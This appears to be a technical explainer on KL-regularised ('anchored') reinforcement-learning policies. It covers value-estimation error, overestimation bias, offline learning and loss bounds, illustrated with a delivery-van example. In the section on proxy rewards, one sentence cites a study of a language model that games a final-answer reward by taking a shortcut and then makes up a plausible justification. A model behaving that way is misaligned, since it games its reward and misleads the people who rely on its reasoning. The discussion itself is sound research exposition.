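# Robustness of imitation-regularised policies to value-estimation error and noise in reinforcement learning

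## What is an anchored policy?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. Many methods estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run and favour the action with the highest estimate. Those estimates come from limited experience and are always somewhat wrong, so an agent that simply takes the highest one will sometimes act on a mistake. One remedy is to keep the agent close to a second policy, a copy of how some demonstrator behaves, by subtracting a penalty from the agent's score as it moves away from that copy. The resulting policy is an anchored policy, and the copy is its anchor. Papers on the subject mostly use the terms "KL-regularised" or "behaviour-regularised" instead.

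### States, actions and values

A *state* is a situation in which a program must choose an action. For a program that routes a delivery van, one state might be that the van is at the depot gate at eight on a rainy morning. The two *actions* are taking the ring road and driving through the town centre, and the *reward* is one point for every parcel that arrives on time. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. For example, a policy might choose the ring road with probability 0.8 and the town centre with probability 0.2 in this state. A complete policy specifies these probabilities for every state the van can be in.

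The road the van takes at eight determines where it is at nine, so the reward from the first few streets is not enough to choose a route by. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Suppose the program's estimates at the gate are 40 parcels for the ring road and 41 for the town centre. The *greedy policy* always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it sends the van through the centre every wet morning. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that greedy choice is optimal when the action values are those of the best possible policy, but this guarantee does not extend to estimates. The gap between an estimated and a true action value is the *value-estimation error*. Some of it may be systematic, caused for example by road works that began last week, and the rest is *noise*, which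 is random, has zero mean and would average out over many independent estimates. Either could easily account for the one-parcel difference between the two routes.

### Learning the anchor from demonstrations

Suppose a driver has worked this round for years and the firm has recorded her choices. Behavioural cloning uses ordinary supervised learning, without rewards, to turn the recordings into a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) choose the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability. They call it the "cloned policy" to distinguish it from the demonstrator's actual policy.

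With few states and actions the answer is a matter of counting. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) adds a smoothing term to the cloning loss and obtains

π0(a|s) = (N(s,a) + 1) / (N(s) + A),

where N(s,a) is the number of times the demonstrator took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of recordings of that state, and A is the number of available actions. If the driver took the ring road on seven of eight wet mornings and the centre once, the clone gives the ring road (7+1)/(8+2) = 0.8 and the centre 0.2. The added one keeps every probability above zero. It also means that in a state with no recordings at all the clone spreads its probability evenly, since it has nothing to go on.

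A clone can drive the van by itself, but small mistakes lead it into states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes further mistakes. It also makes no use of what the agent has learned about reward. Anchoring keeps the clone as a point of reference and lets the agent depart from it when the value estimates favour other actions. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls a clone of human play in this role an *anchor policy*, written π0 here.

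### Measuring the departure

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its anchor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π0(a)),

with the sum running over the actions. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Let the agent toss a fair coin at the depot gate, against the anchor's 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats. For the greedy policy, all centre and no ring road, it is ln(1/0.2) = 1.609 nats.

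The measure is not symmetrical. In the coin-toss case, swapping the two policies changes the result only slightly, from 0.223 to 0.193. For the greedy policy, the swap changes the result from 1.609 to infinity, because the anchor gives probability 0.8 to a road that the greedy policy never takes.

### The regularised objective and its solution

The agent now maximises expected value minus a charge for departure. In a single state this *regularised objective* is

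Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) − λ · KL(π‖π0).

The *anchoring strength* λ sets the penalty, in parcels, for each nat of departure. (Some papers write λ as β, others as 1/η.) The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the best-known form of such a penalty to Emanuel Todorov's 2006 work on control.

The maximum has a closed form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Add a Lagrange multiplier c, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and differentiate with respect to π(a). The derivative, Q(a) − λ·(ln(π(a)/π0(a)) + 1) + c, must equal zero. Solving for the logarithm gives ln π(a) = ln π0(a) + Q(a)/λ + a constant, and exponentiating gives

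π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each weight by the sum over all actions gives probabilities. The first factor is the agent's starting point, which weights each action as the demonstrator would. The second multiplies that weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. Only differences in value affect the probabilities, because adding ten parcels to the estimated value of both roads multiplies both weights by the same number.

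At the depot gate the odds of centre against ring road are (0.2/0.8)·exp(1/λ), which gives the following.

| λ | Probability of town centre | KL from the anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.109 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

When λ is large, the agent copies the driver and the values have little effect. As λ approaches zero, the agent becomes almost identical to the greedy policy. At λ = 1, the anchored policy scores about 40.30 on the regularised objective (40.40 parcels minus a penalty of 0.11). Pure imitation scores 40.20, and the greedy policy scores 39.39 (41 parcels minus a penalty of 1.61).

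*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions on the formula. An action to which the anchor gives probability zero stays at zero whatever its estimated value, because using it would make the divergence infinite. And in sequential decisions, the Q in the exponent is future reward minus the KL penalties of later states. Some algorithms leave those later penalties out. Wu and colleagues distinguish between a penalty inside the value function, which makes the agent account for future departures from the anchor, and a penalty on the policy alone, which covers only the present choice.

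The same objective, or a close variant, appears in learning from logged data (*Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), game search (Jacob and colleagues) and language-model training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives it as the standard objective for language-model training.

### A penalty or a hard limit

A designer can also limit how far the policy may depart from the anchor, instead of penalising the departure. The chosen policy is then the one with the highest estimated value among those within, say, 0.109 nats of the anchor. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) handles such a limit with a Lagrange multiplier. The solution has the same exponential form as the penalised version, with the multiplier in place of λ, but the two versions respond quite differently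 to errors.

Suppose a fault in the data raises the estimate for the town centre from 41 parcels to 50. Under a penalty with λ = 1, the probability of choosing the centre jumps from 0.40 to 0.9998. Under the limit it stays at 0.40, because the multiplier rises to compensate. The limit's weakness is that the agent uses its whole allowance however small the difference in value. It chooses the centre with probability 0.40 if the centre looks better by a hundredth of a parcel, and with probability 0.04 if the ring road looks better by that amount. Under the penalty, the probability stays within 0.002 of the anchor's 0.2 in both cases. A limit in each state therefore guards against a single large error but overreacts to a tiny one near a tie, while a penalty does the reverse.

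Setting a limit also doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within it during training. Wu and colleagues re-ran an earlier method that enforces a limit (on a different measure of distance) by raising the penalty weight whenever the policy exceeds it. At the recommended limit, the weight kept rising throughout training, which implied that the policy almost never met the limit, so the method was in effect a penalty with a large λ.

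### Which way round the divergence goes

The formula above uses KL(π‖π0), with the agent's policy first, which *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) calls arguably the more popular choice. It makes actions expensive where the anchor gives them little probability. The other direction, KL(π0‖π), makes it expensive to abandon actions that the anchor favours. Zhang and Ba work out the best policy for that case too:

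π(a|s) = π0(a|s) · λ/(Z(s) − Q(s,a)),

where Z(s) is a constant above the highest action value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Probability now falls off as a reciprocal rather than exponentially. At the depot gate with λ = 0.1, the ring road keeps a probability of 0.08 under this version and 0.0002 under the usual one.

Practical reasons often decide which version is used. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that the anchor-first version needs samples from the anchor, which a stored dataset supplies, while the policy-first version needs samples from the agent, which an agent in training produces anyway. In mathematical reasoning with a small language model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with the policy first. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*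 (2025) reports better results with the anchor first, but its anchor was a rough heuristic built from the agent's own current policy, so there was little benefit in imitating it closely. Jacob and colleagues used one direction in chess and Go and the other in the board game Diplomacy, and did not find the exact form critical.

Adding a behavioural-cloning loss to the training objective is also a form of anchor-first regularisation. Zhang and Ba expand the anchor-first divergence and find that it depends on the agent's policy only through the average of ln π(a|s) over the anchor's actions, which cloning maximises. The loss acts only in states that occur in the recordings, whereas a KL penalty toward a cloned policy applies in every state where the agent computes it, including states where the clone's predictions are unreliable.

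### Starting from a clone

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to initialise the agent with the cloned policy and then continue with reinforcement learning. Nothing in this later training keeps the agent close to the cloned policy. The starting point affects the first updates, but after that the values alone determine how the policy changes.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) documents how an agent can lose existing skills during fine-tuning. In its account, the agent starts with a decent policy for both the early and late parts of a task, but small errors at the start of fine-tuning keep it from reaching the late part. Meanwhile, the shared network changes and the late-part skills decay. Methods designed to retain the old behaviour improved fine-tuning in every environment tested, and in the dungeon game NetHack they doubled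 the best earlier result for a neural network.

### Moving anchors and uniform anchors

Many algorithms penalise divergence from the agent's own previous policy. The formula is the same, but the anchor moves after every update, so the penalty limits the speed of change and not the total distance. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) describes the exponential formula as an update to the log-probabilities with learning rate 1/λ, and such updates add up. With unchanged values, forty updates at λ = 10, each anchored to the policy before it, land exactly where one update at λ = 0.25 lands: the town centre with probability 0.93, and the driver's preference all but gone. (When the estimates change from one update to the next, the same adding-up can average out noise, a separate merit of moving anchors.)

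Zhang and Ba use a version in between, an anchor whose parameters are a slowly updated average of the agent's own. A learned anchor can also drift by accident if the agent keeps re-cloning it from whatever data is at hand. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied agents that lose access to the original data once they begin to act. Continuing to clone from the agent's new experience quickly erased the original behaviour, and freezing the clone substantially improved results for three algorithms across seven groups of simulated tasks.

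Entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied, is anchoring to a uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. The divergence from this anchor is ln A minus the entropy of the agent's policy, so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. This softens greedy choice, so that at λ = 1 the van takes the centre with probability 0.73 instead of 1, but it uses nothing the driver knew. Conversely, *Know Your Boundaries* (2022) proves that a KL anchor is equivalent to entropy regularisation with each action's value lowered by λ times −ln π0(a|s). At λ = 1 this lowers the ring road's value by 0.22 parcels and the town centre's by 1.61, so the centre must look about 1.4 parcels better before the agent takes it as often as the ring road.

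## Why do small errors in value mislead a policy that maximises it?

When two actions have nearly equal estimated values, a small error can completely change a greedy policy's choice. Suppose a van at the depot gate estimates that it will deliver 40.01 parcels by the ring road and 40.00 through the town centre. It takes the ring road every time. Lowering the ring road estimate by 0.02, or about 0.05%, changes the probability of taking the town centre from 0 to 1.

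*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that the jump comes from picking the action with the largest value. The optimal action values vary continuously with the rewards, so a small change in reward moves them only slightly. But when two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can leave only one of them optimal. Xu writes about language models, where near-ties are common because many different texts can answer a question equally well.

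### The action gap and the 2ε loss

How much a wrong choice costs depends on the *action gap*, which Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, defines for a state with two actions as the difference between their true optimal values. Suppose every estimate lies within ε of the true value. Let a be the action that is truly best and b the one that the greedy policy takes, and write Q̂ for an estimate. Then

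Q(b) + ε ≥ Q̂(b) ≥ Q̂(a) ≥ Q(a) − ε.

The outer inequalities hold because each estimate is within ε of the true value, and the middle one holds because the greedy policy chose b. Rearranging gives Q(a) − Q(b) ≤ 2ε, so a single greedy choice can lose at most 2ε. The loss reaches 2ε only when a is underestimated by ε and b is overestimated by ε. For example, with ε = 1, a ring road worth 41 parcels and a town centre worth 39 can both be estimated at 40, and the van may then take the centre.

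If the gap between two actions' true values exceeds 2ε, where ε is the largest possible error in each estimate, the greedy choice is always correct. If the gap is tiny, the greedy choice may well be wrong, but it loses little value. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that noise does the most harm in between, when the gap is about as large as the noise. For example, if the two estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the greedy policy picks the worse action 47% of the time at a gap of 0.1, for an average loss of 0.05. At a gap of 1, it picks the worse action 24% of the time and loses 0.24 on average. At a gap of 3, it does so less than 2% of the time and loses 0.05 on average.

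The harm therefore depends on how common small gaps are. Farahmand proves that if the proportion of states with a gap below t shrinks like t^ζ, for some ζ above zero, the loss shrinks like ε^(1+ζ), which for small errors is much faster than ε. In a test problem with 500 states, the loss fell roughly as the 1.85th power of the error. However, *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that gaps shrink in proportion to the time between decisions. If a program reconsiders the van's route every second instead of every minute, its gaps are about a sixtieth as large, because one second on the wrong road makes so little difference, but the errors in its estimates need not shrink. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) changed the learning rule to widen the gaps without changing which policy is optimal, and greedy policies performed significantly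 better.

### From one choice to many

The van makes a choice at every junction, and each can go wrong. To add up the losses, most work on the subject uses a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that if all estimates are within ε of the optimal action values, the greedy policy loses at most

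2ε/(1 − γ)

compared with the optimal policy, from any starting state.

Suppose L is the largest loss in any state. In the state where it occurs, the greedy choice loses at most 2ε, by the argument above. The loss from the next state onward is at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2ε + γL, which gives the bound L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, in effect the number of future decisions that count. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

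A problem with a single state shows that the bound cannot be improved. One action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and both lead back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 10 and 9. Errors of 0.5 in opposite directions bring both estimates to 9.5, and if the tie breaks the wrong way, the agent never receives any reward. Its loss is then 10, which is exactly the bound, 2 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9).

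Singh and Yee presented their result as reassurance that small errors cannot cause arbitrarily bad performance. But ε is the largest error in any state, so one badly wrong estimate in a state the agent rarely visits is enough to make the guarantee useless. They also conceded that computing ε requires knowing the optimal values, and that there was little assurance that learning methods would make it small.

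### Why maximising selects overestimates

The bounds so far treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but a policy that maximises estimated value is more likely to choose an action whose value is overestimated. The chosen action's estimate therefore tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a prime cause of failures in reinforcement learning. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions, where a manager who always picks the project with the best forecast should expect it to fall short of that forecast.

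When the errors in the value estimates are zero-mean noise, the chosen action's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) averages zero or more. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the truly best action's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best action's, which averages zero.

The size of the overestimate depends on the number of actions and the shape of the error distribution. The table gives the average overestimate of the chosen action, in standard deviations of a single error, when all actions are equally good and their errors are independent.

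| Number of actions | Gaussian errors | Uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.73 |

The uniform column uses Thrun and Schwartz's formula, e(n − 1)/(n + 1), for n actions with errors spread evenly between −e and e. The values level off as n grows because no error can exceed e. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so each additional action adds another chance of an extreme error.

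In the row for 100 actions, each action is truly worth, say, 10 units, and each estimate is 10 plus an independent Gaussian error with a variance of 1. The highest estimate is below some number v only if all 100 are, so its cumulative distribution is that of a single estimate raised to the hundredth power. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the integral for the mean, which is 12.5 here. On average, the agent expects 12.5 units and gets 10, but it loses no reward by its choice because every action is equally good. If there is also an action worth 12 whose value the agent knows exactly, the greedy policy takes it only if none of the other 100 estimates exceeds 12, which has a probability of 0.10. The other 90% of the time, the agent chooses an action that is 2 units worse.

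Overestimation is worst when the true values are equal. In an example with three options, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts the average disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations when neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original article gave 0.22 for the first figure because of a simulation error.) Errors that all the options share do not harm the choice, but *ADDQ* (2025) notes that local differences in overestimation mislead the agent. The known action in the example loses because its estimate is the only one that cannot be too high.

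### How bootstrapping spreads an overestimate

Agents rarely wait to see the whole future reward of an action. Q-learning, the standard example, updates an estimate from the reward of one step and the estimates at the next state:

Q̂(s,a) ← r + γ · max Q̂(s′,a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Estimating one value from others in this way is *bootstrapping*, and the rule contains a maximum.

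Suppose the state with 100 equally good actions is at the end of a chain, with γ = 0.9. The step into it gives no reward, so the true value of the state before it is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The update uses the highest estimate at the final state, 12.5 on average, and sets the earlier state's value to about 11.3, which is 2.3 too high. This error is systematic, because repeating the update with fresh noise still gives a value about 2.3 too high on average. If the earlier state also has 100 equally good actions with independent errors, taking the maximum there adds another 2.5 before discounting. The estimate one step further back is then 4.3 too high, and the next is 6.1 too high. In a long chain the excess approaches 22.6, more than twice the true value at the end.

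Thrun and Schwartz derived this accumulation and then tested for it in a simulated robot that had to steer round an obstacle to a goal. The highest possible reward was 1, yet with one type of neural network the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more. Even with the method that worked best, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. Their formulas assume independent, uniform errors, which the experiments did not satisfy, so the results agree with the theory only qualitatively. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports a more controlled test, in which Q-learning settled on values above the true optimum when zero-mean Gaussian noise was added to the next-state values. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, proves separate upper bounds on how long positive and negative errors last, and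 the bound for negative errors is tighter. Lee warns that because these are only upper bounds, positive errors need not last longer than negative ones in every run.

A large action gap also gives less protection when errors spread. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* observes that a clearly inferior action can look best if it leads to a region where the estimates are much too high.

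### Why missing actions are the worst case

An agent that acts for itself can correct an overestimate by trying the action that looks best and lowering its estimate when it receives less reward than predicted. An agent that learns only from recorded data can't do this for actions that don't appear in the data.

Suppose the route through the town centre delivers 6 parcels by nine o'clock and brings the van to the station. The best action in the recordings from there is worth 33 more, so the centre is worth 39 in all and the ring road, at 40, is better. There is also an alley behind the station that the driver never used, because a market blocks it. Its true value is 25, but the network that estimates the values has no record of it and extrapolates from similar streets to 36. (Discounting is left out here.) The error then spreads as follows:

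1. The update for the town centre takes the maximum at the station, which is now the alley's 36 instead of 33.
2. The estimate for the centre rises to 6 + 36 = 42, although the recordings contain plenty of trips through the centre.
3. The greedy policy leaves the gate for the centre and then turns into the alley. It delivers 31 parcels instead of 40.

More recordings of the same kind do not help, because each trip through the centre shows the same 6 parcels and arrival at the station, and the update adds the same 36. Only a trip down the alley would correct the figure. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a recursion in which the error at one state and action contains γ times the average error at the next, and note that without new interaction no reward can correct it. Actions missing from the data also tend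 to have the largest errors, since the network must extrapolate their values, and the maximum favours large positive errors. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested training the estimator to predict low values wherever data are sparse.

### Three sources of error

The errors in this section have different origins, and what removes one may leave another untouched.

*Random noise* comes from limited samples and from chance in training. Averaging 25 independent estimates of each of the 100 actions cuts the overestimate from 2.5 to 0.5. Averaged Q-learning, one of the remedies that *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews, averages the estimates used in the update.

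*Systematic error in the value model* remains no matter how many estimates the agent averages. The network's error about the alley is systematic if every network trained on the same recordings makes it. Correcting systematic error takes different data or a better model. Bootstrapping can also turn noise into this kind of error, as in the chain above.

A *proxy reward* is a reward that differs from what the designers want. If the firm rewards only on-time delivery but also cares whether the contents are intact, an agent with exact estimates of on-time parcels would still send the van over the cobbles at speed. Xu describes a language model that is rewarded only for a correct final answer, finds the answer by a shortcut and then makes up a plausible justification. If the proxy is wrong by at most δ at each step, then by Xu's analysis the optimal values shift by at most δ/(1 − γ). The same limit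 holds for the value of any fixed policy, so applying the 2ε argument to whole policies instead of single actions shows that maximising the proxy perfectly loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 20 units. More data about the proxy will not reduce this limit, because they only make the agent better at maximising the wrong reward.

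## How far can a bounded error move an anchored policy?

Lowering the ring road estimate from 40.01 parcels to 39.99 reverses the greedy policy's choice at the depot gate. For an anchored policy with λ = 1 and the driver's clone as its anchor, the probability of taking the town centre rises only from 0.198 to 0.202. This policy depends on the estimates through exp(Q/λ), which varies smoothly, so a small error changes its behaviour only slightly. The size of that change and the loss it causes can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

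### The error needed to reverse a preference

For example, a state might have three actions, A, B and C, with true values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 and anchor probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The agent values A and B correctly but estimates C at 1.2, perhaps because the recordings contain hardly any examples of it. A greedy policy takes C every time and earns 0.2.

An anchored policy gives C more probability than A only if π0(C)·exp(Q̂(C)/λ) is larger than π0(A)·exp(Q̂(A)/λ). Write e(a) for the error in the estimate of action a, so that Q̂(a) = Q(a) + e(a). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

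e(C) − e(A) > [Q(A) − Q(C)] + λ · ln(π0(A)/π0(C)).

The left side is the error in C's favour, here 1.0. A greedy policy goes wrong when this error exceeds the true gap between the actions, 0.8. Anchoring raises that threshold by λ·ln 50, or about 3.9λ, because A is fifty times as probable as C under the anchor. At λ = 0.1 the threshold is 1.19, so the policy still prefers A. At λ = 0.05 it is 0.996, so C becomes slightly more probable than A.

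The margin grows with the logarithm of C's rarity, so making C ten times rarer adds only 2.3λ. If the anchor gave C a one-in-a-million probability, the threshold at λ = 0.1 would be about 2.1, and an error of 2.2 would still reverse the preference.

The margin also works against good actions that the anchor rarely takes. If C's true value were 1.2, the agent would only just prefer it at λ = 0.05 and would still prefer A at λ = 0.1. If the anchor favours the worse of two actions, the margin is negative, and an error smaller than the true gap can make the agent prefer the worse action.

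Below the threshold, C is less likely than A but can still be common enough to do harm. At λ = 0.1 the policy takes C 13% of the time, whereas with correct estimates it would take C less than once in 100,000 choices. The change is also gradual above the threshold, which the error must exceed by λ·ln 9, or about 2.2λ, for C to become nine times as likely as A.

### How far the probabilities can shift

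Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value. Let π* be the anchored policy computed from the true values and π̂ the one computed from the estimates. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the error multiplies the odds of action a against action b by

exp((e(a) − e(b))/λ).

The two errors differ by at most 2ε, so the log-odds shift by at most 2ε/λ. If ε is a tenth of λ, the odds change by at most a factor of 1.22. If ε is three times λ, they can change by a factor of 403, so the bound guarantees little.

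The anchor's probabilities cancel in this calculation, so a uniform anchor limits the shift in the odds just as well as a cloned one. The cloned anchor helps by starting the odds of C against A at 1 to 50 instead of 1 to 1, so multiplying them by the same factor leaves C much less likely.

A similar bound holds for the divergence between the two policies. Let the errors grow gradually from zero to full size, and let π_t be the policy when they have reached a fraction t, so that π_t(a) ∝ π*(a)·exp(t·e(a)/λ). Define ψ(t) as the logarithm of the sum of those weights. Its first derivative is the average error under π_t divided by λ, and its second derivative is the variance of the error under π_t divided by λ². Writing out the divergence and integrating by parts gives

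KL(π̂‖π*) = ψ′(1) − ψ(1) = ∫ t · ψ″(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

A quantity that stays between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε², and the integral of t is one half. Therefore

KL(π̂‖π*) ≤ ε²/(2λ²).

The same limit holds for KL(π*‖π̂), where the weight inside the integral is 1 − t. When the errors are small, the divergence can come very close to the limit. For example, with two equally likely actions and errors of +0.2λ and −0.2λ, the divergence is 0.0196 nats and the limit is 0.02.

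Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the policy, so ε can be half the difference between the largest and smallest errors. In the three-action example, the errors are 0, 0 and 1, so ε is 0.5.

### Why the loss is quadratic

The divergence translates directly into a loss. Let V be the highest value that the regularised objective can reach in a state, which is λ·ln Σ π0(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ). The closed form for π* then says that Q(a) = V + λ·ln(π*(a)/π0(a)). Substituting this for Q in the regularised objective of any policy π leaves

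V − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The loss from using π̂ instead of π* is therefore exactly λ·KL(π̂‖π*), which is at most ε²/(2λ). Halving ε divides this bound by four but only halves the greedy bound of 2ε. This is because the regularised objective has a smooth maximum, near which a small change in the policy barely lowers its value. Without the penalty, expected value is linear in the probabilities, and its maximum is normally at a corner where one action has probability 1. An error can then move the policy all the way to another corner.

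A policy's estimated and true objectives differ by at most ε, so maximising the estimated objective can lose at most 2ε of the true one, whatever λ is. This limit is smaller than the quadratic one when ε exceeds 4λ.

In the three-action example at λ = 0.2, the loss in the regularised objective is 0.038, far below the limit of 0.625. The limit allows for a policy that takes the most overestimated and most underestimated actions half the time each, whereas this policy takes C less than 5% of the time. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that replaces ε² with the average squared error over the actions that π̂ takes, which gives a tighter limit of 0.12 here.

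The proof requires that no estimate be too low, and the algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain estimates to achieve this with high probability. Without this condition, the formula can fail. Suppose two actions are equally likely under π* and the agent underestimates one of them by 10λ. The agent then almost never takes that action, so the error adds little to the average, and the formula gives a loss of 0.002λ when the actual loss is 0.69λ. The limit ε²/(2λ) does not need the condition because it uses the largest error, even if that error is on an action the agent rarely takes.

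### Adding up the loss over many decisions

For a task with H steps, Zhou and colleagues give an identity that adds up the losses:

loss = λ · E[ Σ KL(π̂(·|s)‖π*(·|s)) ].

The sum runs over the H steps, and the expectation is over the states that π̂ visits. The proof applies the one-state argument at each step. The loss from a state onward is λ times the divergence there plus the expected loss from the next state onward, and unrolling this gives the sum. If every estimate is within ε of the true value at every step, the total loss is at most Hε²/(2λ). With a discount factor γ, the same argument gives a bound of ε²/(2λ(1 − γ)). The values here are those of the regularised problem, with the penalties of later states already subtracted.

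With ε = 0.1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.5, compared with 20 for Singh and Yee's greedy bound. The two figures measure different things, because the 0.5 is a loss in the regularised objective and leaves out the reward that the agent gives up by staying near its anchor.

Errors also tend to grow with the length of the task, because bootstrapping carries them from later steps to earlier ones. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, which follows a method from *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the error at one step is at most the sum of the one-step errors still to come. If each of these is at most 2b, the total loss over a task of H steps is at most 2H³b²/λ, so doubling H multiplies this bound by eight. Adding the one-step errors gives another bound, 2Hb, which does not depend on λ. The first bound is smaller only when b is below λ/H², which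 is 0.0025 for a 20-step task with λ = 1.

### The price of anchoring

Designers usually care about reward alone rather than reward minus a penalty. The bound below is a short derivation from the results above, not a theorem from one of the papers. Let a* be the action with the highest true value in a state, and let L = ln(1/π0(a*)), which is the divergence between a policy that always takes a* and the anchor.

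1. Always taking a* scores Q(a*) − λL on the regularised objective, and π* scores at least as much.
2. The policy computed from the estimates, π̂, scores at most ε²/(2λ) less than π*.
3. The expected reward of π̂ is at least its score, because the penalty is never negative.

It follows that

Q(a*) − E[Q(a) under π̂] ≤ λL + ε²/(2λ).

The term λL is the loss due to anchoring, and it remains even when every estimate is exact. The other term is the effect of the error. Raising λ increases the first term and reduces the second, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = ε/√(2L). The limit is then ε√(2L). This is lower than the greedy limit of 2ε only if L is below 2, that is, if the anchor gives the best action a probability above e⁻², or about 0.135.

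| Anchor's probability of the best action | Best λ for the bound | Limit on the loss | Greedy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.50ε | 0.67ε | 2ε |
| 0.5 | 0.85ε | 1.18ε | 2ε |
| 0.2 | 0.56ε | 1.79ε | 2ε |
| 0.135 | 0.50ε | 2.00ε | 2ε |
| 0.05 | 0.41ε | 2.45ε | 2ε |
| 0.01 | 0.33ε | 3.03ε | 2ε |

The table compares worst-case limits, and the policy with the larger limit can have the smaller actual loss. With exact value estimates, for example, the greedy policy loses nothing, while the anchored policy still loses some reward by staying close to its anchor. That loss is often much smaller than λL. When the best action's value exceeds the others by much more than λ, the anchored policy takes that action nearly every time, and the reward it gives up shrinks exponentially as λ falls.

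Setting λ from an estimate of ε that is double or half the true value raises the limit by 25%. An estimate that is off by a factor of ten makes the limit about five times as large.

The reward lost to anchoring also accumulates over many decisions. In the discounted example with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, suppose the anchor gives the best action a probability of 0.5 in every state. At λ = 1, the effect of the error is at most 0.5, but the loss from anchoring can reach 69, compared with the greedy limit of 20. Reducing λ to 0.085 lowers the limit on the sum of the two to 11.8. An anchoring strength that makes the policy very insensitive to error can therefore be a poor choice for reward.

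### The three-action example in full

The table applies the formula to the three actions at several anchoring strengths. The estimated value is the policy's expected value under the agent's own estimates. The last column gives the true value of the policy the agent would have computed with a correct estimate for C.

| λ | A | B | C | Estimated value | True value | True value with correct estimates |
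|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.259 | 0.021 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| 0.2 | 0.881 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.963 |
| 0.1 | 0.866 | 0.006 | 0.128 | 1.023 | 0.895 | 0.997 |
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0.522 | 1.104 | 0.582 | 1.000 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 1.200 | 0.202 | 1.000 |
| Greedy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 0.200 | 1.000 |

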